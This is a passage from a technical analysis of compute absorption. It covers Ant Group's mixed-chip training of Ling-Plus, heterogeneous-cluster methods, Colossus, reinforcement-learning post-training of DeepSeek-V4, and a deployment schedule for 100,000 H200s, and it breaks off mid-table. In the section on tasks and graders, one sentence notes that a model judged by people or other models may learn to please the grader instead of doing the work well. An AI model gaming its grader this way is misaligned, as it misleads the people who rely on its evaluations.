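Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, has described one of the few attempts to train a large model on several kinds of chip. In March 2025 it presented Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active for each token. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) reports that Ant pre-trained the model on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. By the usual formula, this training took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as DeepSeek-V3.

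### Ant's five kinds of chip

The paper identifies the chips only by letter, in order of how easily Ant could get them. The last column is a guess based on the chips' speed and memory.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory | Price per hour | 8-bit FP8 | Probable identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 yuan | No | Huawei Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 yuan | No | Perhaps an Alibaba chip |
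| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 yuan | No | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 yuan | Yes | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 yuan | Yes | Nvidia H20 |

Ant said it had trained on both domestic and Nvidia chips, according to China Daily. TechNode (2025), summarizing a Bloomberg report, mentions Nvidia and AMD hardware as well as chips from Alibaba and Huawei. The Bloomberg report's title, *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips* (Chen, 2025), mentions only the Chinese chips.

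Zeng and colleagues estimate that pre-training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on chip D and 5.08 million yuan, or 20% less, on a cheaper system. At the listed prices, 6.35 million yuan would buy about 231,000 hours on chip D. If the cheaper system used only chip A, 5.08 million yuan would buy about 726,000 chip-hours, so Ant would need about three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

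The saving also depends on how scarce Nvidia's chips are. Ant's price for chip D is nearly twice the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. A large inflow could easily cut that price by a fifth, which would eliminate the saving. Better software might have saved more than cheaper chips did. DeepSeek needed only 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens to train V3, which does more arithmetic per token than Ling-Plus.

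### Moving a run between clusters

Ant seems mostly to have moved the training job from one cluster to another instead of running it on different makers' chips at once. The old cluster saves a checkpoint, a program called Babel copies it to the new cluster along with the training data, and another program starts the version of the training code written for the new chips. Just listing 190 million files for copying took more than six hours, until the engineers ran the listing in parallel and cut the time to about ten minutes.

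Each cluster can use a single type of chip, so fast chips don't have to wait for slow ones. A lab can also use whichever cluster is free, but the run can go only as fast as that cluster allows.

The main trouble came after the engineers moved training to different chips. They had already checked that basic operations gave matching results on both platforms, yet the loss followed a different course on the new chips. They then compared the two training programs module by module and found discrepancies that had each looked negligible in a short test. The programs differed in how they split matrices among chips and in how they calculated an extra penalty that keeps the experts evenly busy, and some communication operations were wrong. Once predictions matched, the engineers still had to correct the adjustments to the router.

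After the repairs, versions of Ling-Plus trained on chips A and D scored almost the same, for example 82.3% and 82.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It is unclear whether the two versions were pre-trained separately or differed only in later stages. Ling-Plus roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge it was weaker than DeepSeek-V3.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

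Running one job on several kinds of chip at once is harder, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 fast chips and adds 10,000 that are half as fast. If it splits the work of each training step equally, each fast chip has half as much to do as before and finishes in half the time. Each slow chip needs twice as long for the same share, so the step takes as long as it did without the slow chips. If the lab instead gives each fast chip twice as much work as each slow one, they all finish together, and the cluster is as fast as 15,000 fast chips.

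An equal split does real harm when the speeds are further apart, as with H200s and H20s.

| Cluster | Equal split | Split in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fast chips alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With 10,000 half-speed chips | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 H200s with 10,000 H20s | 3,000 | 11,500 |

*Speeds are in equivalents of the fast chip, before any losses from communication.*

Chips also differ in memory, not just speed. *MemX* (2026) describes a cluster in which one maker's chip has a theoretical speed of about 300 trillion FLOP per second and 32 GB of memory, while another's has 256 trillion and 64 GB. The first chip was slower in real training, despite its higher theoretical speed. Splitting a 32-layer model by measured speed would give the first chip about 14 layers, but eight layers filled 88% of its memory.

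Number formats cause a similar problem. Only two of Ant's five chip types support the 8-bit format FP8, so a joint run on all five would have to use 16-bit numbers throughout or convert between formats wherever data passes between different types of chip. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the newest chips would lose the extra speed they get from 8-bit arithmetic.

The chipmakers' communication libraries are also incompatible. Nvidia's NCCL and Huawei's HCCL each rely on features of their own company's chips, so neither can run an all-reduce that includes the other company's chips. General-purpose libraries can connect the two kinds of chip, but they copy the data through each server's main memory, which is slow.

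### One kind of chip per stage

The most common remedy is pipeline parallelism, in which developers divide a model's layers into consecutive stages and pass each batch of data from one stage to the next. If every stage contains only one kind of chip, the heavy all-reduces stay among identical chips, and only intermediate results cross from one maker's chips to another's. Developers assign fewer layers to slower chips and use chips with a lot of memory for the early stages, which have to store intermediate results for more batches at once.

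In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this method at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with software from DeepLink, the laboratory's project for making one program run on many makers' chips. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, 256 each of four kinds, and compared the speed with the combined speed of the four groups running separately. The mixed cluster reached 104% of that combined speed when the total batch grew with the number of chips, and 77% when the batch stayed at the size used for a single group.

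The result above 100% is possible because each chip gets work that suits it. One of the four kinds of chip was short of memory when it trained alone, so it had to discard intermediate results and recalculate them. In a mixed cluster, another kind of chip could run the early stages, which need a lot of memory.

For a large run, 77% is the safer estimate, because the model eventually learns less from each token as batches grow. At that efficiency, the half-speed chips in the example would speed up the run by 16% instead of 50%. Adding the H20s to the H200s would make the run about 11% slower than on the H200s alone.

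Splitting the layers evenly made each step 26% longer in a test on 1,408 chips, and sending data through the servers' main memory made it 10% longer. The search program took at most about 12 seconds to find a good split.

Tang and colleagues ran speed tests on up to 2,432 chips, far from the scale of a frontier run. At its best speed, the 1,024-chip cluster would take more than four and a half years to complete the 10^25 FLOP run in the first section.

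Ant's accuracy check was also fairly loose. Ant trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each kind of chip and accepted an average difference in loss of up to 1.5% from Nvidia's A100. The differences were 0.4 to 1.2%, while those in DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training stayed within 0.25%. Ant's experience suggests that such differences could matter over a full run.

### Shared communication software and looser synchronization

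Different makers' servers can usually connect to the same kind of network. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that uses this network to send data directly from one maker's chip memory to another's. For an all-reduce, each maker's own library does the additions within its group of chips, and HetCCL exchanges the partial results between groups. The all-reduce reached at most 71% of the slower maker's normal speed, though operations that only move data did much better.

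In their training test, two servers with Nvidia A800s and two with another maker's chips together trained an 8-billion-parameter model 56% faster than the two Nvidia servers alone. That is about 80% of the two pairs' separate speeds added together. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, also with small models.

Several newer systems automatically search for the best way to split a model, but they only mix chips from the same maker. *Poseidon* (2026) covers three kinds of Ascend chip with speeds of 376, 313 and 280 trillion FLOP per second. With equal numbers of each, an equal split would waste only about 13% of their combined speed, so a better split would gain less than it would with H200s and H20s. *ETH* (2026) tests similar mixes on up to 128 servers, with models of up to 175 billion parameters. Such tools could be useful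 for Huawei's Ascend 950, which comes in many versions.

Another remedy is to let groups of chips train separate copies of the model and periodically merge the copies. Ant adopted one such method, EDiT, in which each group can train for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so faster groups complete more steps before the next merge.

Google took the idea further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of its TPU chips, four from each of two generations. A central program collected parts of each group's copy of the model, merged them and sent the result back while the groups kept training. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips spent 84% of the time on useful work. When none had to wait, that rose to 100%, but the model got noticeably worse because the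 program often merged the work of just one group. Having the program wait briefly for more groups restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

This method looks promising for training on chips from different makers, since the groups exchange only parameters and need no shared all-reduce. But Google tested it on its own chips, and the largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters. A frontier lab would take a considerable risk by relying on it for its most expensive run.

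No lab has publicly shown that it pre-trained a frontier model on several makers' chips. Ling-Plus probably comes closest, but it was not at the frontier and seems to have been trained on different chips mostly one after another. Cunningham also finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips.

### Three Nvidia generations in Colossus

Colossus is a milder case, because all its chips use Nvidia's CUDA and NCCL. In July 2025, xAI added about 30,000 B200s to the cluster's 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The investment bank Mirae Asset blames this mix for very poor efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The bank says xAI used only 11% of the chips' theoretical speed and moved its main training to Colossus 2, which uses only Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

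The mix of chips can't explain most of that. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, and the whole cluster equals 276,000 H100s. If xAI had split the work equally among all 230,000 chips, it would have lost 17% of their combined speed. That would lower a typical utilization of 40% to about 33%, which is still three times the reported figure. xAI could also have avoided this loss by running a large job on only the H100s and H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed.

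xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus 1 before the B200s arrived, so the headline claim that it couldn't train Grok there is wrong. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis still considered Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster able to work as one, excluding Google's. It is more plausible that xAI moved because Colossus 2 had newer chips and more of them.

### Separate jobs for old and new chips

A lab can avoid most of these problems by keeping the final run on the new, uniform chips and giving the old ones separate jobs. Cunningham recommends this division for China's many smaller chip brands, which can run experiments, evaluations, fine-tuning and inference while large Ascend clusters do the main training. DeepLink and SenseTime's SenseCore can already assign separate jobs to different makers' chips. Old chips can also generate rollouts during reinforcement learning.

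If the final run uses a fifth or less of a project's computing, as Cunningham estimates, at least four fifths goes to other jobs. The half-speed chips in the earlier example provide only a third of the combined computing power, so the lab could use them only for those jobs and leave them out of the final run.

Some old chips are also better at these jobs than their arithmetic speed suggests. In Ant's tests with its smaller model, Ling-Lite, one chip E generated 5,869 tokens per second and one chip C generated 5,451, although C is more than twice as fast at arithmetic. If chip E is the H20, its fast memory probably explains this. Ant also found that evaluation scores differed between clusters by less than 0.5% on average, so a lab can check a new model on old chips.

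Experiments are harder to move entirely to old chips. A lab can compare data mixtures or model designs on them, but it has to measure training speed and test number formats on the new chips. If the old chips come from another maker, engineers also have to maintain two versions of the training code.

A joint run makes the most sense for a company that receives a small number of H200s and already has many H800s. The two chips run the same software and have the same arithmetic speed, so giving each chip an equal share of the work wastes little. The engineers would still have to fit the work into the H800's smaller memory and allow for its slower links. ByteDance, for example, could use a delivery of 10,000 H200s to enlarge an H800 cluster without the months of work that adding Ascend chips might take.

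## Post-training DeepSeek-V4 and reinforcement learning as a faster use of new chips

On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, 14 weeks after the preview. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reports that the architecture was the same and that DeepSeek credited the model's improvement entirely to post-training. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 7.3 to 54.4.

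A lab that receives new chips could likewise improve a model it already has and skip the final run, which needs one large, reliable cluster for a month or more. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, and most of it can run on scattered groups of chips, including chips designed for serving users. Labs might therefore be able to put an inflow of chips to use this way in weeks.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

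Each round of reinforcement learning starts with a set of tasks, such as math problems or bugs in a program. One group of chips, the generators, runs the current model and produces several rollouts for each task. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) typically used 48 tasks with 16 rollouts each in its math experiments, or 768 rollouts per round.

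A grader then scores the rollouts. For a math problem, it can compare the final answer with the known one, and for a software bug, it can run the program's tests. The training program subtracts the average score for the same task from each rollout's score. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. A second group of chips, the trainers, adjusts the parameters to make successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. If all 16 rollouts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from that task.

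Finally, the trainers send the new parameters (also called weights) to the generators, and the next round begins.

### Why generation takes most of the chips

Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it (2 operations per active parameter instead of 6), but it uses chips much less efficiently. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active parameters from memory while its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Generating many rollouts at once helps because they can share some of these reads, but each rollout also needs memory for data about its earlier tokens, which limits how many fit on a chip.

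Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, compared generation and training speeds at the data company Snowflake. They used Nvidia's B200 chips to train a Qwen model with 6 billion active parameters to fix software bugs. Each generator produced about 710 tokens per second, while each trainer processed up to 4,438 in a separate test. The two counts differ slightly in what they include, since trainers also process text that the model read but did not write. Even so, the gap explains why Yao and He used three servers for generation and one for training.

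Generating 710 tokens per second at 2 × 6 billion operations per token takes about 8.5 trillion operations per second, less than half a percent of a B200's theoretical speed. Generation therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic speed unused, and memory speed matters more. An H20 has slow arithmetic but about five sixths of an H200's memory speed, so it could generate rollouts nearly as well as an H200.

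Generation also needs far less interconnect. Yao and He divided their generators into groups of four chips and gave each group a complete copy of the model. Chips within a group exchange data constantly, but the groups don't need to exchange data with each other. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it fits easily on one eight-chip H200 server.

Generators and trainers only have to exchange tasks, finished rollouts and new parameters. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry the 284 gigabytes of V4-Flash in about four minutes and the 1.6 terabytes of V4-Pro in about 21 minutes, both less than the 22.4 minutes that Yao and He's rounds took on average. In pre-training, DeepSeek-V3 completed a step roughly every 20 seconds, and its chips exchanged data many times within each step, so a line this slow would have stalled the run.

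### Training on outdated rollouts

In the simplest version of the loop, the trainers wait for the rollouts, and the generators then wait for the new parameters. Most labs avoid this idle time by training asynchronously, so that both groups work continuously, but some rollouts then come from a version of the model that is several updates old. The training program corrects for this by comparing how likely the old and current versions are to produce each token. The correction becomes less reliable as the difference between the two versions grows.

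Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous methods. In the first, the generators finish a large batch with one version of the model, and the trainers make several updates from that batch. In the second, called PipelineRL, the generators switch to the new parameters as soon as they arrive, even in the middle of a rollout. Both methods reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute. It worked best when the trainers could run at most eight updates ahead of the generators.

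With Yao and He's 22.4-minute rounds, eight updates take about three hours, which is more than enough time to copy V4-Pro to a distant site. But Khatri and colleagues found the limit of eight updates with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, and larger models or different tasks may tolerate less delay.

The correction also assumes that generators and trainers calculate the same probabilities. They usually run different programs, so their results differ slightly, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to these differences. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the last layer of the model, the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 52% to 61%. Yao and He found that their two programs often sent the same token to different experts, which explained about 96% of the mismatch. They solved this by recording which experts the generators chose and using the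 same ones in training. The record takes 960 bytes per token, or 129 gigabytes for a round of 1,024 rollouts at the maximum length.

Yao and He had this problem with a single type of Nvidia chip. The mismatch would probably be larger if a lab generated rollouts on Ascend chips and trained on H200s. The lab could still divide the work this way, but it would first need to check the rollout and training programs against each other as carefully as Ant Group did when it moved Ling-Plus between clusters.

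Rollouts are easier to interrupt than pre-training. DeepSeek's scheduler can take chips away from any job at any time, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The lab's software saves each token as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout can continue later. Restarting it from the beginning would bias the model toward shorter answers, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption. With this kind of software, a company could use the chips that serve its customers for rollouts at night. It could also add each new server as soon as it works, instead of waiting for the whole cluster.

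### SLAI T-Rex and post-training on Ascend chips

The trainers still need a program that can update the whole model, which is the harder part of moving to Huawei's chips. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which worked with Huawei, wrote one for both V4 models on the Ascend 910C. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how the team specialized the models in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries or staffing a factory. This training did not include reinforcement learning, which the paper leaves for future work.

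The team first continued pre-training on a mixture of general text and operations research material, then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 worked examples. For much of the continued pre-training material, a program generated an optimization problem and a solver calculated the answer. A model then turned the problem into a business case and solved it from the text alone. The team kept the case only if the model's answer matched the solver's.

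In one run, a stability test, the team fine-tuned V4-Flash on 50,000 examples with 128 Ascend 910C processors in eight servers. The paper gives 64 GB of memory per chip, half that of a complete 910C package, so the cluster probably had only 64 packages. The run finished all 800 steps without a numerical failure. Each step used 128 sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so the whole run used at most 839 million tokens, or about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Even at 10% MFU, it would have taken less than four hours. The test therefore shows that the program works, but not that a large Ascend cluster can run it for weeks.

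According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government said the group had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4-Pro. The announcement did not say how long the run lasted, so its total compute is unknown. This run is separate from the V4-Flash test, which used 128 processors.

For V4-Pro, the paper reports an MFU of 34.2%, up from 11.7% with the publicly available training program. Before the improvements, the team measured communication at 52% of the chips' working time. Much of the gain came from dividing the model differently among the chips and from faster kernels, some of them optimized by an AI agent. The final MFU is close to DeepSeek's for V3 on H800s if both are calculated from 16-bit theoretical speeds. These results also show how much the update step depends on good links and careful engineering,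 even on a Huawei supernode.

The training improved both models at operations research. V4-Flash's average score on four tests in the field rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, and V4-Pro's rose from 70.2% to 77.3% under more generous scoring that allowed four attempts. V4-Flash's scores on general tests changed by less than two points. Before the team cleaned its training examples, using 50,000 of them gave worse results on three of the four tests than using 10,000, probably because the larger set repeated more of the model's own mistakes.

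The paper appeared in July 2026, about three months after DeepSeek released the V4 preview. The team adapted the software and completed the training within those three months, unless it had early access to the model. That is faster than DeepSeek's own move to Ascend, but the team did not have to pre-train a model or generate rollouts at scale.

### V4-Flash before and after July 2026

DeepSeek's July update is a better test of what post-training can add to a leading lab's model. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) describes it as an upgrade for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists DeepSeek's scores for the old and new versions.

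| Test | Type of task | V4-Flash, April | V4-Flash, July | V4-Pro, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code project | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 |
| Cybergym | Cybersecurity | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Using software tools | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mixed agent tasks | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 |

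The new version also improved a lot in independent tests, though less than on DeepSWE. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 50 points on its general index, 10 more than the April version and 6 more than V4-Pro, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (IT之家, 2026). *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* adds that the new version came second among open models on a test of office work, behind Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.

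By the earlier estimates, V4-Pro took almost four times as much pre-training compute as V4-Flash. On this index, three months of post-training made up for more than this difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to V4-Pro, which had not yet received the new post-training and would probably improve too.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* reports that the model generated 210 million output tokens on the index, compared with a median of 62 million for similar models. A model that writes more needs more chips to serve each user, so part of an inflow could go to running the improved model instead of training the next one.

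It is unclear how much of the July training was reinforcement learning. For the preview, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as math or coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. In this method, the merged model generates its own rollouts, and the training program adjusts it to match the probabilities the relevant specialist assigns to each token. DeepSeek probably used a similar method in July.

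Training specialists separately suits a lab with many new chips. The specialists don't depend on one another, so each can train on its own small cluster, even in a different city, and the lab only has to bring the finished models together. Yao and He's whole system used 32 chips, so a lab with 10,000 could run about 300 systems of that size at once. But V4-Flash would need larger systems, and the lab might not have 300 experiments worth running.

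The 14 weeks between the two versions do not measure the training time, because DeepSeek may have started on the update before it released the preview, and it missed its own mid-July target. The lab also already had its chips, software and tasks. The amount of computing it used is unknown, so the case can't show how much faster the update would have been with more chips.

### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning on 200,000 chips

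Post-training could absorb a large inflow of chips only if it can use very many of them. DeepSeek's early post-training did not need that many. Based on figures from Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the clearest example at the other extreme. xAI said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training on Colossus, which by then had 200,000 chips. Khatri and colleagues compare the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 with the more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

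If "the scale of pre-training" means as many chip-hours as Grok 3's pre-training, which by the earlier estimate took a little over three months on 100,000 chips, the work would have taken about seven weeks on 200,000. The full cluster was ready in February, but almost five months passed between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI also had to improve its software and collect checkable tasks in many fields beyond math and programming. For at least part of that time, xAI was probably not limited by its number of chips.

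### How the gains flatten

Khatri and colleagues looked at how much a model gains from more reinforcement learning, in experiments that used over 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They describe success on new problems of the same kind with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computing and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value they found for ScaleRL, their best method, a run that uses C_mid gets 50% of the possible gain. Twice as much computing gets 80%, and four times as much gets 94%. Eight times as much adds less than 5 percentage points to that.

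The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. A lab could use this method to estimate from a short run whether a longer one is worth the chips.

The ceiling depends on the setup. It rose when the researchers used larger batches or allowed rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although both changes slowed early progress. A lab with many new chips has enough compute for both. The ceiling was also much higher for a larger mixture-of-experts model, which matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. An old or small base model could therefore limit what a lab gets from its new chips, and only another pre-training run would then raise that limit substantially.

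Most labs may still be well below the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that scores usually level off only at more compute than most budgets allow. Before that, each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the score. The paper's forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute used to make them, but less so for coding and planning than for math. Both papers imply that the first chips a lab adds bring the largest gains. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 should help about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, at a tenth of the cost, and the gains shrink as the model nears its ceiling.

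### Rollouts from distant sites

Groups of generators work independently, so they don't have to be in one building. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with rollouts from contributors' computers around the world, while a central group of trusted chips updated the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up 64 gigabytes, so a contributor with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can download each new version in about nine minutes.

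This is evidence that the loop works over the ordinary internet, though with a model far smaller than V4. For its next large model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect instead did the post-training on a single cluster of 512 H200s over about two months. A single site is easier to run, but distant sites are useful to a lab that has no better place for its chips.

The option could be valuable to Chinese companies. One of China's small, half-empty data halls with room for 400 H200s could run 50 copies of V4-Flash, one per server, and generate rollouts for trainers elsewhere. The H200s in Hong Kong could do the same for trainers on the mainland if their owners found power for them one batch at a time.

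Chinese companies also already own many H20s. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) used these chips for reinforcement learning with texts of more than 2 million tokens. Training normally keeps intermediate results for the whole text in memory. LongStraw instead processes the long shared prompt once, stores only what the rollouts need from it, and then trains on one rollout at a time. With Zhipu's GLM-5.2, it completed the whole loop, including generation, scoring and an update, on 32 H20s.

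The GLM-5.2 test consisted of a single update from two rollouts, and it changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The test is good evidence that H20s have enough memory for such work, but not that they could do it quickly. Their slow arithmetic matters little for generation but would slow the updates, so a lab with both chips would do better to train on H200s and generate rollouts on H20s.

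### Tasks, graders and the length of each round

Besides chips, a lab needs tasks for the model to learn from. A task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the lab needs harder tasks as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling on its performance. Software can check many tasks in math and programming. In fields such as law or management, people or other models have to judge the results, and the model being trained may learn to please the grader instead of doing the work well.

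Agent tasks also need ordinary processors, which a shipment of AI chips includes only in small numbers. These processors run sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run commands, for example to fix a bug, without affecting other systems. DeepSeek's platform manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. A lab that expands its generators tenfold may have to expand its sandboxes as well.

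The sandboxes can also leave generators underused. In Yao and He's run, about a third of the agent sessions were waiting for a command to finish at any given time. A lab can start more sessions to use the spare capacity, but only until the chips run out of memory.

Long tasks create another problem that more chips can't solve. If a rollout takes four hours and the trainers update the model every 22.4 minutes, the model that produced the first tokens is almost 11 updates old by the end. This exceeds the limit of eight that worked best for Khatri and colleagues. More chips could shorten the time between updates, but the first tokens would then be even more outdated. The lab can instead use larger batches, which improve each update but don't make updates faster.

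The updates have to happen in sequence, and some runs need thousands of them. Khatri and colleagues' largest run had 7,400. At 22.4 minutes per update, 7,400 updates would take 115 days and 1,000 would take almost 16. Training ten specialists in parallel for 16 days each takes no longer than training one, but a single specialist in very long tasks could still take months to train.

The trainers also need to be in a cluster with fast links. If a quarter of the chips are trainers, as in Yao and He's system, a 10,000-chip run on one model needs a cluster of about 2,500 chips. That is about the size of DeepSeek's cluster for V3, and the largest Chinese companies have had clusters that size for years. A lab could use its existing cluster for the updates and the new chips only for rollouts.

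### Weeks to begin, months to a better model

The known cases took longer than a few weeks from start to release, even where the computing itself was short.

| Model | Chips | Post-training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s | Mostly reinforcement learning | 12 days for the reinforcement learning, including R1-Zero |
| Grok 4 | Up to 200,000 Nvidia chips | Reinforcement learning | Almost five months after Grok 3 |
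| INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | About two months of training |
| SLAI T-Rex models | Ascend 910Cs | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning | About three months after the V4 preview |
| V4-Flash, July version | Unknown | Share of reinforcement learning unknown | 14 weeks after the preview |

A lab that already serves its own model on Nvidia chips could probably start generating rollouts on new H200s within days of installing them, because it needs little new software and can begin with the first few servers. Reinforcement learning can therefore put new chips to use within weeks, but a clearly better model would more likely take two to four months, because the lab also has to prepare tasks, compare training methods, merge the specialists and test the result. That is still somewhat faster than the roughly five months DeepSeek needed for V3 after settling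 the design.

A lab could put a delivery of 10,000 H200s, like those to ByteDance and Tencent in the summer of 2026, entirely into post-training and make large gains. If it used several hundred thousand chips this way, each additional chip would add much less, unless the lab had far more tasks or a stronger base model. A company with that many chips would therefore probably start reinforcement learning on the first servers and pre-train a new base model on the rest.

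## What the cases share, and a schedule for 100,000 new chips

The waits in the eight cases range from about three months for the new V4-Flash to about three years for Meituan's work on Chinese chips. The cases start and end at different points, so an average would mean little. The table shows which stage delayed each company most, and whether preparation, money or a political decision could have shortened it.

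| Case | Longest stage | Time | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus | Final run of Grok 3 | Perhaps just over three months | A smaller model |
| Chinese labs' Nvidia stockpiles (DeepSeek-V3) | Model design and trial experiments | Most of 14 months or more | Preparation; from mid-2024, more chips |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | Import permission | Almost a year so far | A political decision |
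| Huawei's Horinger campus | Building and filling halls | 20 months for the first AI hall | More chips and perhaps money |
| DeepSeek's move to Huawei's software | Porting the training program | About two years, if V5 trains in 2027 | Preparation and better chips; a political decision could have made it unnecessary |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | Adapting software to Chinese chips | About three years | A political decision, for the same reason |
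| Ant Group's Ling models | Making different chips give matching results | Undisclosed | Earlier tests, or money for one kind of chip |
| Post-training of DeepSeek-V4 | Post-training and testing | About 14 weeks | Preparation of tasks and graders |

xAI is the only company here whose longest stage was the final run, and it chose the size of that run itself. In most of the other cases, the slow work needed few new chips or none. Huawei could build halls at Horinger before it had chips to put in them, and Meituan started its port with about a thousand chips. A company that finishes such work before a delivery removes it from the absorption time. This is probably the main reason why some buyers are so much faster than others.

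Money helped most where it could shorten a wait, as when xAI rented generators instead of waiting for grid power. It would have helped DeepSeek less, because each of its trial experiments depended partly on the one before.

Political decisions directly held up the Hong Kong chips. They also prompted the two software ports, since DeepSeek and Meituan would have had little reason to leave Nvidia's software if they could have bought its chips freely. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China, as chief executive on November 23, 2026. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, nevertheless see little relief for Chinese buyers. One consultant they interviewed expects Nvidia to become stricter about export rules.

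A typical buyer would probably be slower than these companies. Most of these cases are public because a company succeeded and then described its work, while DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train R2 became known only through anonymous sources.

### Assumptions for 100,000 H200s

Suppose 100,000 H200s, the most that one Chinese company may buy under its US license, clear customs and arrive together. They need about 130 megawatts of IT power. The buyer has trained models on Nvidia chips before, owns a good base model and has settled the design of the next one.

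At about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 35% MFU and 85% productive time, the cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Both percentages are slightly lower than in the earlier examples because a new cluster rarely runs smoothly at first. At this rate, a run the size of Kimi K3's, which Cunningham estimates at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, takes about 10 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known in mid-2026, takes about 200 days, using Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

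If a powered hall is ready, the buyer only has to install and test the servers. xAI had 100,000 chips online about 61 days after the first rack arrived and ran them together after about 84, so two to three months is a reasonable range. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. But CoreWeave can rent out a hall piece by piece, while a large final run needs most of the cluster.

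If the buyer has to refit a hall, the schedule allows two to five months for that work before the racks can go in. xAI worked on its empty factory for two months before the first rack arrived. For Colossus 2, more than seven months passed between buying the warehouse and starting the first cluster. Subtracting two to three months for installation leaves about five for the building.

The schedule allows 12 to 18 months for a new site, in line with the first phase of Envision's Galaxy campus and Huawei's building at Wuhu.

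### Months from delivery to a model

| Milestone | Ready hall | Refitted hall | New site | Work that can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
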